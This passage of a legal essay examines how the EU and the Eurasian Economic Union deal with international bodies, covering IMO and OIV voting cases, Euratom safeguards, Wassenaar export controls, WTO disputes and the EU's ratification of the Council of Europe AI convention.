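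The Commission sued Greece for making this suggestion without the EU's approval. Britain supported the Commission (notice of the judgment, Official Journal of the European Union, 2009). The court ruled against Greece. According to the case summary *Case C-45/07, Commission v Greece* (2009), the court reasoned that the proposal began a procedure that could lead the IMO to adopt new rules. These would affect the regulation, because the EU legislature had made the convention's security chapter and the code part of EU law.

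Greece invoked the clause that is now Article 351 because it had joined the IMO before it joined the EU. But that clause applies only when an older treaty and EU law impose conflicting obligations, and Greece itself maintained that there was no conflict. IMO membership allowed Greece to make proposals but did not require it to. The court again distinguished between what a treaty allows and what it requires in a case about the Berne Convention.

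Greece also complained that the Commission had refused to put its idea before an EU committee on maritime security. The judges thought the Commission could have allowed a debate there, but held that a failure by the Commission would not entitle a member to act alone. A government with a useful technical idea must first persuade the Commission and its fellow members, and if the Commission does nothing, the idea may never reach the IMO.

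The judgment extended the ERTA principle considerably. In the 1971 case the members were about to accept binding obligations, whereas the Greek proposal bound nobody. Cremona (2009), in *Extending the Reach of the AETR Principle*, points out that the principle now covers a unilateral act that only starts a process, even though the resulting rules would not bind the EU directly. The strongest reason for this extension is that the regulation copied the IMO's rules. If the IMO changed them, the EU would have to follow or let its law diverge from its members' obligations, so it had an interest in the discussion from the start. The reasoning is less persuasive for a checklist, which might only have helped governments apply rules that everyone already accepted.

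A larger dispute over the IMO's Net-Zero Framework now tests the same limits. The framework would amend MARPOL to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, and the IMO was due to vote on it in October 2025. Saudi Arabia instead proposed a year's delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49. Protothema's *IMO* (2025) reported that Greece and Cyprus departed from the EU line by abstaining. The EU is not bound by MARPOL, but it has its own rules on ships' emissions, so it can claim a say in how its members vote on this amendment.

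Reporter.gr's *Κατά της Ελλάδας και της Κύπρου η ΕΕ για την αποχή* reported that the Commission was considering legal action against Greece and Cyprus. Legal sources told the outlet that a case would be hard to make, because the position agreed by the 27 governments did not expressly mention a vote on postponement. The duty of sincere cooperation might still have required the two governments to oppose postponement, since delaying a measure can defeat it as effectively as voting it down. But a court would have to find that they should have inferred this from a position on the substance of the measure.

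Greece has more influence where the EU must act unanimously. Lloyd's List reported that Greece had the reference to the IMO plan removed from a text that all 27 governments had to approve. Reporter.gr identifies the text as the EU's negotiating text for the 2025 UN climate conference.

Greece went further in January 2026, when its energy minister met his Saudi counterpart in Riyadh and agreed to work on a joint proposal to the IMO about the framework, according to Agence Europe's *Greece and Saudi Arabia wish to submit joint proposal*. A report in Cyprus Shipping News described the matter as one of exclusive EU competence. If Greece submitted such a proposal without the EU's agreement, the facts would closely resemble those of 2009, and the Commission's case would be much stronger than its case over the abstention. The IMO has postponed its decision again, and Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero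 Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported on 30 November that adoption could not come before 2027.

A breach of this kind has consequences only within the EU. The IMO's rules determine whether a proposal or a vote is valid, and under them Greece is a member state like any other. The EU can take Greece to court afterwards, but it cannot withdraw the Greek vote. MARPOL and the convention on safety at sea bind the members but not the EU, so other governments can hold only the members responsible under those treaties.

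### Wine: votes that the Council decides

The International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV) recommends wine-making practices, methods of testing wine, and purity standards for the substances wine-makers use. Its recommendations do not bind governments. Intergovernmental organisations can apply to join, but the EU had only guest status when a dispute arose over how the 21 EU member states in the OIV should vote.

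Until June 2010 those members coordinated their positions on their own initiative. The Commission then tried to bring the process under EU law. The Council did not adopt the Commission's first two proposals, in 2011, so the members continued to agree among themselves. On 18 June 2012, four days before an OIV assembly in Izmir, the Council adopted a decision by qualified majority, with Germany voting against. The decision fixed a position on 27 draft resolutions, which the EU countries in the OIV had to express "acting jointly in the interest of the Union". If new scientific information emerged, they had to ask the assembly to postpone the vote until the EU had settled a new position.

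Germany, supported by seven other governments, asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Council had used Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to establish positions "on the Union's behalf" in a body set up by an agreement, when that body adopts "acts having legal effects". Germany argued that the EU could hardly have a position in a body where it could not vote, and that non-binding recommendations had no legal effects. The advocate general agreed with Germany on both points (Peers, 2014).

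The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments on 7 October 2014. Article 218(9) does not require the EU to be a party to the agreement that set up the body. The EU regulated most of the wine market, and it could exercise its power to do so through the member states that belonged to the OIV. The court had said the same about the IMO in the Greek case.

The judges found that OIV recommendations had legal effects through EU law. One regulation required laboratories to test wine by the OIV's published methods. Another provision required the Commission to "base itself" on OIV recommendations when it authorised wine-making practices. An OIV vote in Izmir could therefore change what a wine-maker in Germany was allowed to do, although international law did not require Germany to follow the recommendation.

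This account of how the rules worked is sensible and answers Germany's second argument well. If the OIV's members voted to replace a test, the EU's law on testing would change without any vote in the EU institutions. The Council had good reason to want control over that step.

The EU creates the legal effects itself when it refers to an organisation's recommendations in a regulation, and so gains the power to direct its members' votes there. This is a problem for governments outside the EU, which had no say in the arrangement. They now face 21 votes in the OIV cast according to an EU decision, on which EU countries outside the OIV also vote. Völkerrechtsblog's *International organizations soon blocked by EU's external powers?* (2014) warned that the judgment could make other organisations less effective. Konstadinides, in *External Representation*, sees such disputes as raising a question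 about how the EU and its members divide their powers.

The warning has some force, because delegates who must follow an agreed position have less room to compromise during a meeting. The 2012 decision let them accept changes to a draft only if its substance stayed the same. But the members had already been coordinating their votes for years without any obvious paralysis. The decision mainly affected Germany, which could previously refuse a common line and now had to vote for one it had opposed.

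### Nuclear inspection: a joint agreement

In nuclear inspection, by contrast, the regional body signs an agreement alongside its members. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, admits only states. Article III requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposals for an international AI agency, carries out these checks. Each of these states makes its safeguards agreement with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

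That phrase accommodated Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has the same member states as the EU and shares its institutions but is legally separate. By the time of the negotiations, European Commission inspectors were already checking that operators in the member states used nuclear material as they had declared. The Soviet Union objected that relying on them would allow Western Europe to inspect itself. Euratom's members did not want a second full inspectorate in their plants.

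The compromise was an agreement of April 1973, in force since February 1977, between the IAEA, Euratom and those of Euratom's members that had no nuclear weapons. Members that joined later have acceded to it. Each side has its own obligations:

- The member states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.
- Euratom applies its own safeguards and undertakes to cooperate with the IAEA.
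- The IAEA makes use of Euratom's system but must be able to verify its findings, including by making independent measurements.

A power station in Belgium reports its uranium stocks to the European Commission, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors from both organisations can visit the plant. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with the IAEA and Euratom covering the civil material it chooses to offer for inspection.

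The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons binds only the states, because Euratom is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty. The inspection duties bind both Euratom and its members, so the IAEA can deal directly with the organisation that holds the records and employs the inspectors. This solves a problem left open in the ILO, where only the members answered for what the EU did. But Euratom has no vote in the IAEA. The agency's board of governors, made up of states, decides whether a country has broken its safeguards obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council.

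Other governments accepted this arrangement because Euratom already ran a useful inspection system, which its members would not easily have given up. The Court of Justice strengthened Euratom's position in 1978 with a ruling, requested by Belgium, on a draft convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. It held that the members could join only if Euratom also became a party for the matters within its powers. The final convention was open to regional organisations, and Euratom joined it. Such a ruling cannot compel outside countries to admit a regional body, but it can give them a reason to do so if they want its members to take part.

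### Export controls: turning an informal list into law

Since 1996, the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, now about forty, have agreed lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods that can also serve military purposes). Each government promises to control exports of the listed items under its own laws. The promise is political and there is no treaty, so a country that breaks it cannot be sued. EU members take part individually, but the EU itself is not a participant.

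Exports to outside countries are part of the EU's trade policy, an exclusive competence, so the EU has its own dual-use regulation. Annex I of the regulation, last recast in 2021, lists the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and it largely reproduces the lists of Wassenaar and three similar groups. EU exporters are therefore legally bound by a list that only politically commits the governments that drew it up. The regulation also applies in Cyprus, which did not belong to Wassenaar when the EU adopted the regulation.

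National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the Commission updates Annex I, the control list, through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. The changes must reflect commitments member states have accepted in the export control groups or by treaty. National authorities decide on individual licences.

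Wassenaar works by consensus, so any participant can block an addition to its lists. Russia is a participant and has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). If the EU could only have copied Wassenaar's lists, Russia could have blocked additions to the EU's list too.

In a white paper of January 2024 the Commission proposed to get around this by having the members confirm that they had accepted commitments on the blocked items, after which it would add the items to the EU list. The members did so on 23 May 2025, and the Commission adopted the update on 8 September. The update added controls on quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and chips with very high computing performance. Many of these items appear in a new "500 series" of entries that exists only in the EU list.

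The EU repeated the method in 2026. The members told the Commission on 15 April that they had accepted further commitments, and a new list took effect on 20 November. The 2025 list covered chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. The new one also covers chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and have enough performance per square millimetre.

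It is debatable whether the regulation allows this. The Commission may amend the list only to reflect commitments that the members have accepted, and Wassenaar had adopted none on the blocked items. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* describes the latest commitments as accepted by members within the arrangement, while National Law Review places them outside the arrangement's consensus decisions. An exporter who needed a licence for one of these chips could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

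The Commission would have a good answer, because its power depends on the members having accepted a commitment, not on a formal decision by the forum. But if any commitment the members declare is enough, they can extend the EU list whenever they all agree, and the requirement of an international basis means little. The Parliament and the Council could have stopped both updates by objecting. That makes the method easier to defend politically, but it does not settle what the regulation allows.

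Members also keep some freedom. For reasons of public security or human rights, a government may require licences for goods not on the EU list, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chip-making machines. Each country decides its own licence applications. If another member has recently refused a licence for essentially the same transaction, the country must consult that member first. It may still approve the export, but it must give that member its reasons.

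## The Eurasian Economic Union: a regional body bound by its own treaty

The Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) is in much the same position as the EU was in 1970, when the Dutch traders applied for their apple licences. It sets a common external tariff for Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia, but it does not belong to the WTO, whose rules limit members' tariffs. All five countries except Belarus are WTO members. The Court of Justice had to infer from the EU's history that the GATT bound the EU, but the EAEU's founders settled the question in a treaty of 19 May 2011, more than a year before Russia became the first of them to join the WTO.

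### Importing the members' promises

Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had formed a customs union by 2011, and all three wanted to join the WTO. A Russian parliamentary committee saw that they "may encounter contradictory international commitments", according to TASS's *State Duma ratifies bill on WTO norms priority over Customs Union commitments*. For example, Russia might promise the WTO a low duty on refrigerators while the customs union required a higher one.

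Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the Customs Union* (English translation, 2016) makes the WTO agreement part of the customs union's legal system on the day a member joins the WTO, on the terms that member has accepted. This applies only to matters that union bodies have the power to regulate or that union treaties already govern. The common tariff may not exceed the rates the new WTO member has promised, unless WTO rules allow it.

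Article 2 requires the members to bring union law into line with the WTO rules. Until they do, the WTO rules prevail over the union's treaties and the decisions of its bodies. Neither the union's bodies, including its court, nor a treaty among the members may cancel or limit the members' rights and duties under the WTO agreement.

The EAEU took over from the customs union in 2015, and Annex 31 of its founding treaty preserved the 2011 treaty. The law firm Sorainen's *Vsemirnaya torgovaya organizatsiya. Poryadok razresheniya sporov* (2019), a Russian-language guide to WTO disputes, therefore treats the 2011 treaty as a direct source of EAEU law.

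The arrangement also helped Russia keep the promise it made on joining the WTO that measures of the customs union's bodies would comply with WTO rules. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Attribution of the measures of an international organization to a member* (2016) questions whether a state can in practice make promises about an organisation in which it is only one member. The 2011 treaty largely resolves that doubt, because the other members had agreed to follow the same rules.

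### When the promises differ

The treaty was fairly simple to apply while Russia was the only WTO member in the customs union. Russia's partners cut their external duties along with it, according to BOFIT (2015), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Kazakhstan then joined the WTO on 30 November 2015 on more liberal terms than Russia's. The Diplomat (2015) puts the average tariff Kazakhstan agreed to at 6.1 per cent, while *Issues of regulating customs tariffs in EAEU* (2017), an article in a Kazakh university journal, describes the country's average as falling from 10.4 to 6.5 per cent.

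The 2011 treaty provided for differences between members' WTO commitments. A member that joined the WTO later had to aim for commitments as close as possible to those of the first to join, and needed the other members' consent for substantial differences. If tariff commitments still differed, the members had to negotiate a harmonised rate with the affected WTO countries.

In practice the members kept the common tariff but agreed to let Kazakhstan charge lower duties on about 3,500 kinds of goods, around a third of the tariff, according to *Kazakhstan’s Accession to the WTO* by the IPM Research Center, a Belarusian institute. The EAEU's executive approved the first list of exemptions in October 2015, with 1,347 headings, according to *Commitments of the Republic of Kazakhstan within WTO* by Atameken, Kazakhstan's chamber of entrepreneurs.

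Suppose the common tariff on a type of shoe is 10 per cent and Kazakhstan has promised the WTO 6 per cent. An importer in Almaty pays 6 per cent, but the shoes remain under customs control. Deloitte explains that this control is meant to stop such goods from moving on to other EAEU countries. An importer in Omsk, Russia, pays 10 per cent and can sell anywhere in the EAEU. Kazakhstan keeps its promise, but the arrangement partly undermines the customs union, in which goods should cross internal borders freely once duty has been paid.

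Kazakhstan's schedule in the WTO's tariff database provides for the possibility that the EAEU will unify export duties. In that case, according to the text quoted in The Diplomat, Russia's list of commitments would also bind Kazakhstan.

Belarus has the least favourable position. The 2011 treaty lets a member outside the WTO depart from the imported rules, but only where the members have yet to adjust union law or where its own national law governs the matter. It must notify the union's executive of each departure, and it cannot depart from the common tariff once the EAEU has lowered it. Belarus therefore gave up some protection for its producers when Russia joined the WTO, and gained no rights in other WTO members' markets. Sorainen adds that Belarus cannot use the WTO's dispute procedures. Belarus accepted these unequal terms by signing the treaty.

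### The Eurasian court and WTO law

Companies soon tried to use WTO rules against the customs union's anti-dumping duties. Their first cases went to the court that the EAEU's predecessor, the Eurasian Economic Community, ran from 2012 to 2014. Boklan and Lifshits (2019) trace the rulings in *Eurasian Economic Union Court and WTO Dispute Settlement Body*. In June 2013, in a case brought by the Ukrainian engineering company Novokramatorsky, the court described union treaties as special rules for relations among the members, but held that WTO agreements prevail if the two conflict. On appeal, the judges found no conflict between the union's anti-dumping treaty and the WTO's. In 2014 the court relied on both when it upheld duties on graphite electrodes from India.

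The EAEU's own court replaced an earlier court in 2015. A year later, the new court had to decide which outside treaties it could apply when the company General Freight brought a customs classification dispute against the Eurasian Economic Commission, the EAEU's executive. The appeal judges required that every EAEU member be a party to the treaty and that the treaty concern a field in which the EAEU has a common policy. Judge Chaika, who dissented, would have replaced the common-policy requirement with a requirement that the members had conferred the relevant competence on the EAEU.

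This test resembles substitution but is easier to meet, because it does not require the members to have transferred all their powers in the treaty's field. If the Court of Justice had applied it to ship pollution, the shipowners would have had a good case, since every EU member had ratified MARPOL and the EU had a common transport policy. The WTO agreements do not meet the test, however, because Belarus is not a party to them.

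It also fits poorly with the court's statute. Rovnov and Sporysheva (2018), in *The Court of the Eurasian Economic Union*, note that the statute requires the court to apply treaties to which the states in a dispute are parties, even if other members are not. The likely explanation is that General Freight was suing the Commission, so no state was a party to the dispute and the judges needed another way to choose the relevant treaties.

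WTO rules should not need this test, since the 2011 treaty already makes them part of the union's legal system. Boklan and Lifshits nevertheless conclude that the EAEU court may use WTO law only to interpret EAEU law, not apply it directly. They rely mainly on the WTO's claim to exclusive jurisdiction over disputes under its agreements. That claim is strong against a government that takes a WTO complaint to another court, but weaker against a company that asks the EAEU court to annul an EAEU decision, because the company is relying on a rule that the members placed in union law.

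The court has since used WTO law more as an aid to interpreting the union's own rules. In 2017 the Ukrainian steelmaker ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih challenged anti-dumping duties on its products. The judges consulted the GATT, the WTO's anti-dumping agreement and WTO panel rulings to interpret the EAEU's rules, and upheld the duties in full. Neither court struck down a union measure for breaching WTO law in any of the rulings that Boklan and Lifshits describe.

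A successful claimant would also gain less than in the EU. Rovnov and Sporysheva explain that the court can declare a measure unlawful but must reject claims for damages. National courts could refer questions to the court's predecessor but cannot refer them to the current court, and Mikhaliova calls the loss of that procedure the most regrettable change. The Commission cannot bring cases, although Russia told the other WTO members when it joined that the customs union's executive would be able to challenge breaches of WTO commitments in court.

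### Russia answers for the union's tariff

Outside governments can bring a complaint at the WTO against any EAEU country that is a WTO member, without going through the Eurasian court. The EU did so in October 2014 over Russia's import duties (DS485). Russia had promised to charge no more than 5 per cent on certain paper products, but charged 15 or 10 per cent, according to AJOT's *WTO confirms Russian import duties violate WTO rules*. For palm oil and refrigerators, the common tariff set a minimum charge, so the duty on a cheap refrigerator could exceed the promised percentage.

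The panel first had to decide whether these were Russia's measures, because the EAEU had adopted them (WTO, 2016). Collecting the duties at the border was plainly Russia's act, but the EU was challenging the tariff itself. The panel noted that Russian and international law obliged Russia to apply the common tariff, and that customs declarations showed it doing so. It therefore presumed that Russia would apply the disputed rates and attributed them to Russia. Russia never contested this, and even asked the panel to find that rates the EAEU had since amended complied with Russia's obligations.

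The International Economic Law and Policy Blog reads this as a finding that Russia had adopted the tariff as its own, and calls it "a rather slender basis" for the conclusion. It would have been simpler to say that the common tariff was also Russian law. The criticism is fair, and the ruling is weak authority against a member that disputes the point. An earlier panel gave firmer support in a 1999 case about Turkey's customs union with the EU, reasoning that states remain responsible for the wrongful acts of a common organ unless a treaty provides otherwise.

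The panel found that eleven of the twelve measures broke Russia's commitments. It rejected the twelfth claim, that the EAEU systematically set duties above the promised rates, because the EU had not proved that such a practice existed. Russia could not change the tariff by itself and had to rely on the Eurasian Commission. The Commission amended the paper duties in January 2017, before the May deadline for compliance. As Boklan and Lifshits note, Russia would have remained in breach if the Commission had refused.

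### Volkswagen's vans

The second major dispute, DS479, began when the Eurasian Commission decided in May 2013 to impose anti-dumping duties on light commercial vans. The rates were 23 per cent for German vans and 29.6 per cent for Italian ones (Agence Europe's *WTO Appellate Body upholds condemnation of Russian taxes on light commercial vehicles*). Automotive Logistics reports that the two countries had been exporting vans worth €120 million a year, and that the trade nearly stopped in 2013.

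Volkswagen asked the predecessor court to annul the decision. The judges dismissed its claim on 7 October 2014 because the company had added facts missing from the complaint it first had to make to the Commission. Judge Tatiana Neshataeva dissented, arguing that no rule prohibited new facts and that the dismissal denied the company access to justice. The EU had already requested consultations with Russia in May, and the WTO established a panel thirteen days after the dismissal.

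The Eurasian Commission had carried out the investigation, but the EU brought its complaint against Russia. According to the WTO appeal report, Russia was then the only WTO member in the customs union, so no other government could have answered for the duties. The panel found that the investigators had left GAZ, a large Russian van maker, out of the industry whose losses they were measuring, which distorted their conclusion that imports had caused the harm. The investigators had also ignored the effect of the financial crisis on prices and kept information confidential without good reason.

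The WTO's Appellate Body upheld these findings in March 2018. The duties expired in June, so the Commission did not have to cancel them, but the exporters had faced them for the full five years. Boklan and Lifshits suggest that the long WTO case might have been unnecessary if Judge Neshataeva's view had prevailed.

After Kazakhstan joined the WTO, a complainant could choose whom to sue. In 2017 Ukraine requested consultations with Kazakhstan over EAEU duties on steel pipes, and Russia asked to take part because the same duties protected its market. Boklan and Lifshits think complainants choose the country the goods are going to.

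Ukraine's dispute with Russia over railway equipment concerned a member's own conduct. Russia accepted safety certificates that Belarusian authorities had issued for goods made in Belarus, Kazakhstan or Russia, but refused to recognise those issued for Ukrainian goods. In 2018 a WTO panel found the refusal discriminatory. Russia argued that the refusal was not a binding measure and that the EAEU's technical regulation applied wherever the goods came from. If Russia was right about the regulation, its officials had departed from union law as well as WTO law.

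### How the treaty compares with substitution

The 2011 treaty applies wherever the EAEU has powers, whereas substitution requires a full transfer of powers. If the EU had been bound by a similar clause for aviation, the US airlines could have asked the Court of Justice to decide whether the EU's carbon market complied with the Chicago Convention.

The 2011 treaty also works where some members of the regional body have not joined the outside agreement, whereas substitution applies only where all of them have. Belarus is not a WTO member, but it accepted WTO rules through this treaty with its neighbours, which allows it to depart from some of them.

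WTO commitments rank higher in the EAEU than international agreements do in the EU, where the founding treaties and fundamental rights prevail over such agreements. The 2011 treaty bars the members from limiting WTO duties by agreement among themselves. This ban seems to cover the EAEU's own founding treaty, although the members could amend or end the 2011 treaty. Boklan and Lifshits conclude that the EAEU cannot claim an autonomous legal order like the EU's while the 2011 treaty applies. A Eurasian judge would therefore find it harder to reason as the Court of Justice did in *Kadi*.

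Substitution has the advantage that a court can apply it to any treaty, including one that the founders of the regional body never considered. The 2011 treaty covers only the WTO, so for other agreements the EAEU's court must use its test from the General Freight case. However, the drafters of the 2011 treaty accepted each member's future promises in advance, without knowing what they would be. The EU's treaties do something similar for asylum policy when they refer to "other relevant treaties".

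Neither method makes the regional body itself answerable to outside countries, which are not parties to the 2011 treaty and cannot enforce it. They can enforce the commitments that Russia and the other WTO members in the EAEU made to them directly, and the 2011 treaty makes those commitments easier to keep. Romania had to choose between an arbitration award and a European Commission order, whereas EAEU law required Russia's partners to help bring the common tariff into line with WTO rules.

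## The Council of Europe's AI convention: the EU as a party

In May 2026 the EU ratified, in its own name, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Eurasian Economic Union, by contrast, has not consented in its own name to the WTO agreements. None of the EU's member states has signed the convention, which is not yet in force because too few others have ratified it.

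The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that also drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. All the EU's members belong to the organisation, but it is separate from the EU and easy to confuse with the Council of the EU.

### Negotiation and ratification

In December 2021, a preparatory committee reported on what a legal framework for AI might contain, and the Council of Europe's governments then asked a second committee to write a convention. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part as observers, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

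The EU, the United States, Britain and seven other states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to Leblanc's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that Europe's AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on selling and using AI systems, was "going global". Her remark overstated the Act's influence on the convention, since the drafters also drew on texts from the G7 and UNESCO and took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

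The EU took another twenty months to ratify the convention. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, arguing that the convention would support a coherent approach to AI outside the EU, according to CADE's *EU moves to ratify international treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*). The member governments approved the convention on 21 April 2026, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

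### Why it is not in force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, the EU's, which counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if enough states had ratified it in the last week of October, it would not have taken effect until February 2027.

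The EU's decision to join without its member states makes the threshold harder to reach. Its 27 members are more than half of the Council of Europe, and any three of them could have met the requirement for member states. The three must now come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed.

A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories. The register shows no signature from France, Germany or Italy, so the leaflet is right only if the EU's signature counts as theirs.

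Until the convention enters into force, the EU has only a limited duty under it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the slow ratification, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. For example, an outside government could complain if the EU used AI to suppress dissent, but not if it submitted a report late.

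### The claim that only the EU may join

*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) explains why the EU joined without its member states. The convention's scope and substance coincide "to a large extent" with the AI Act and related EU laws, so concluding it might affect common EU rules or alter their scope. Under the ERTA principle, that gives the EU exclusive competence. The decision therefore states that "only the Union should become a party".

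The Commission's 2024 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2024)264* (2024), described the convention's scope as coinciding with EU law, without qualification. The final wording is narrower and more accurate. In 1993 the Court of Justice used the same phrase as the final wording about the ILO's labelling rules for chemicals, which members could no longer accept outside the EU institutions. The AI convention sets minimum standards, like the ILO's workplace safety rules, which remained within the members' competence. Article 22 of the convention allows parties to give wider protection. But the AI Act mostly harmonises fully, which generally prevents members from adding rules of their own, so the labelling rules are the closer comparison.

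Not every government accepted this reasoning. In August 2024, 24 member states voted in favour of signing and three abstained. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records a protest from Portugal, which argued that the convention concerned shared competences, especially on matters the AI Act leaves out. National security remains each member state's own responsibility, but the convention does not fully exclude it, because governments must still respect international law and democratic processes when they use AI to protect it.

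Italy made a similar argument a year later, when the governments voted unanimously to ask for the Parliament's consent. In the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), it also pointed out that the AI Act needs national legislation to take full effect. That point is weak, because members often pass laws to carry out EU rules in fields where they can no longer make treaties. Portugal's argument is better, because under the part-by-part method of the ILO case, a few clauses could still fall within the members' powers. But the condition attached to national security mostly repeats duties that governments already have under other treaties, so a finding in Portugal's favour would change little.

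An overlap "to a large extent", as the EU described it, would not have been enough for substitution. If the 27 governments had ratified the convention and the EU had not joined it, that description would have counted against any claim that the convention bound the EU.

### Twenty-seven votes

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will recommend how to interpret it and consider amendments. The convention leaves the number of votes for each party to the conference's rules of procedure, which the conference must adopt by consensus within twelve months of entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state.

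If all twenty other signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own. Other parties may well object, and under the consensus rule one sustained objection is enough to block the request. But they would gain little by blocking it if the 27 states then joined separately and voted the same way, as EU law would require.

If the EU cannot get the 27 votes, the Commission is expected, under the decision of April 2026, to propose as a fallback that the members be allowed to accede alongside the EU. In 2024 the Commission said only that it would consider "other appropriate courses of action", and it insisted on its right to decide what to propose. France replied in its own statement that the two-step plan had to be followed rigorously, and that it would examine "all appropriate steps" if both the votes and the separate accession failed.

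An EU member state could still join the convention now, because it is open to every state in the Council of Europe. If France ratified it, the ratification would be valid under international law and would bind France, even though France would be breaching EU law. Greece's proposal at the International Maritime Organization created the same kind of problem.

### How the convention accommodates the EU

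Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) opens it to the Council of Europe's members, the states that helped to negotiate it and the EU, which is named explicitly. The convention has no general clause for regional bodies. Under Article 31, others can join only by invitation, and only states can be invited, so the Eurasian Economic Union could not join even if every party wanted it to. The only permitted reservation is also limited to states, and is for federations whose central government cannot legislate for their constituent states.

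Outside countries also receive no list of which matters belong to the EU and which to its members. The EU declared that the convention applies to its territory "with regard to the competence of the Union". Within those limits, Article 216(2) will make the convention binding on the members under EU law, so a Spanish ministry that uses AI to allocate benefits will have to comply. A foreign government would complain to the EU about the ministry. If Portugal is right that some of the convention falls outside the EU's powers, nobody has accepted that part on behalf of the 27 states.

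Under Article 27(2), EU members that become parties themselves must apply EU rules among themselves on matters within the convention's scope, while applying the convention in full towards other parties. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause. It also covers non-EU parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which mainly concerns countries in the EU's internal market, such as Norway. As long as the EU alone is a party on its members' behalf, the clause applies to almost nothing.

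Article 27(2) would matter a great deal if the EU's members acceded, because it settles in advance whether EU law governs AI matters between them. The ICSID convention has no such clause, which left British and EU judges room to disagree about whether EU law governed the Micula award. Article 27(2) would not settle a claim by an outside country that the members' treatment of one another defeated the AI convention's purpose, because the clause does not override that purpose.

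### What the convention leaves out

The exclusions made it easier for the EU to join, because they remove most of the subjects over which its members are most protective. Article 3 treats the three main ones differently:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, provided that they comply with international law. A system with both security and civilian uses stays covered for the civilian ones.
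- **National defence.** The convention does not apply at all. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's own founding statute.
- **Research and development.** Systems that are not yet available for use are outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The member governments have told the Commission not to discuss national security in the Conference of the Parties, although the convention's condition on compliance with international law could easily come up there.

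The convention applies directly to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other firms, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, which the EU will do through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

### Could anyone have part of the AI Act struck down?

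Once the convention is in force, it will meet the first condition in *Intertanko*, that the treaty binds the EU. The EU has consented to it, so no one will need to rely on substitution. The convention will then rank above the AI Act. The Council's decision provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU laws, but this only determines how the EU carries it out and cannot protect the Act from a higher-ranking treaty.

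The second condition, that litigants can rely on the treaty, will probably defeat almost any challenge. Most of the convention's duties begin with the words "adopt or maintain measures", and the explanatory report accepts guidance and other non-binding measures as compliance. The report describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" and says the convention is not intended to create new human rights. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". To decide from this wording whether an exemption in the AI Act is too wide, a judge would have to make a policy choice that the convention leaves to the parties. The Court of Justice refused to apply the Kyoto Protocol's clause on aviation fuel for much the same reason.

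If his regional body had joined the treaty, the silo owner in the earlier example could rely on a ban on a named fumigant, but not on a requirement that each party maintain measures ensuring that grain storage respects public health.

Article 14 gives a claimant the best chance. It requires measures that include "an effective possibility" for people to complain to the authorities about human rights violations resulting from AI. If the EU amended the AI Act so that a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system could no longer complain to any authority under the Act, the claimant could point to a fairly definite result that the EU had failed to secure. But Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a party's other international obligations do, and in a way consistent with its legal system. The EU could reply that data protection law still allowed a complaint. The claimant would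 do better to rely on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter.

The convention's character is less of an obstacle to relying on it in court than that of the law of the sea, because it is meant to protect individuals and does not mainly balance the interests of states. However, the parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, with no compulsory court, and the Court of Justice gave weight to similar features when it refused to let importers rely on the GATT. The Court could decide either way on the convention's character, but the wording would probably settle the case before it reached that question.

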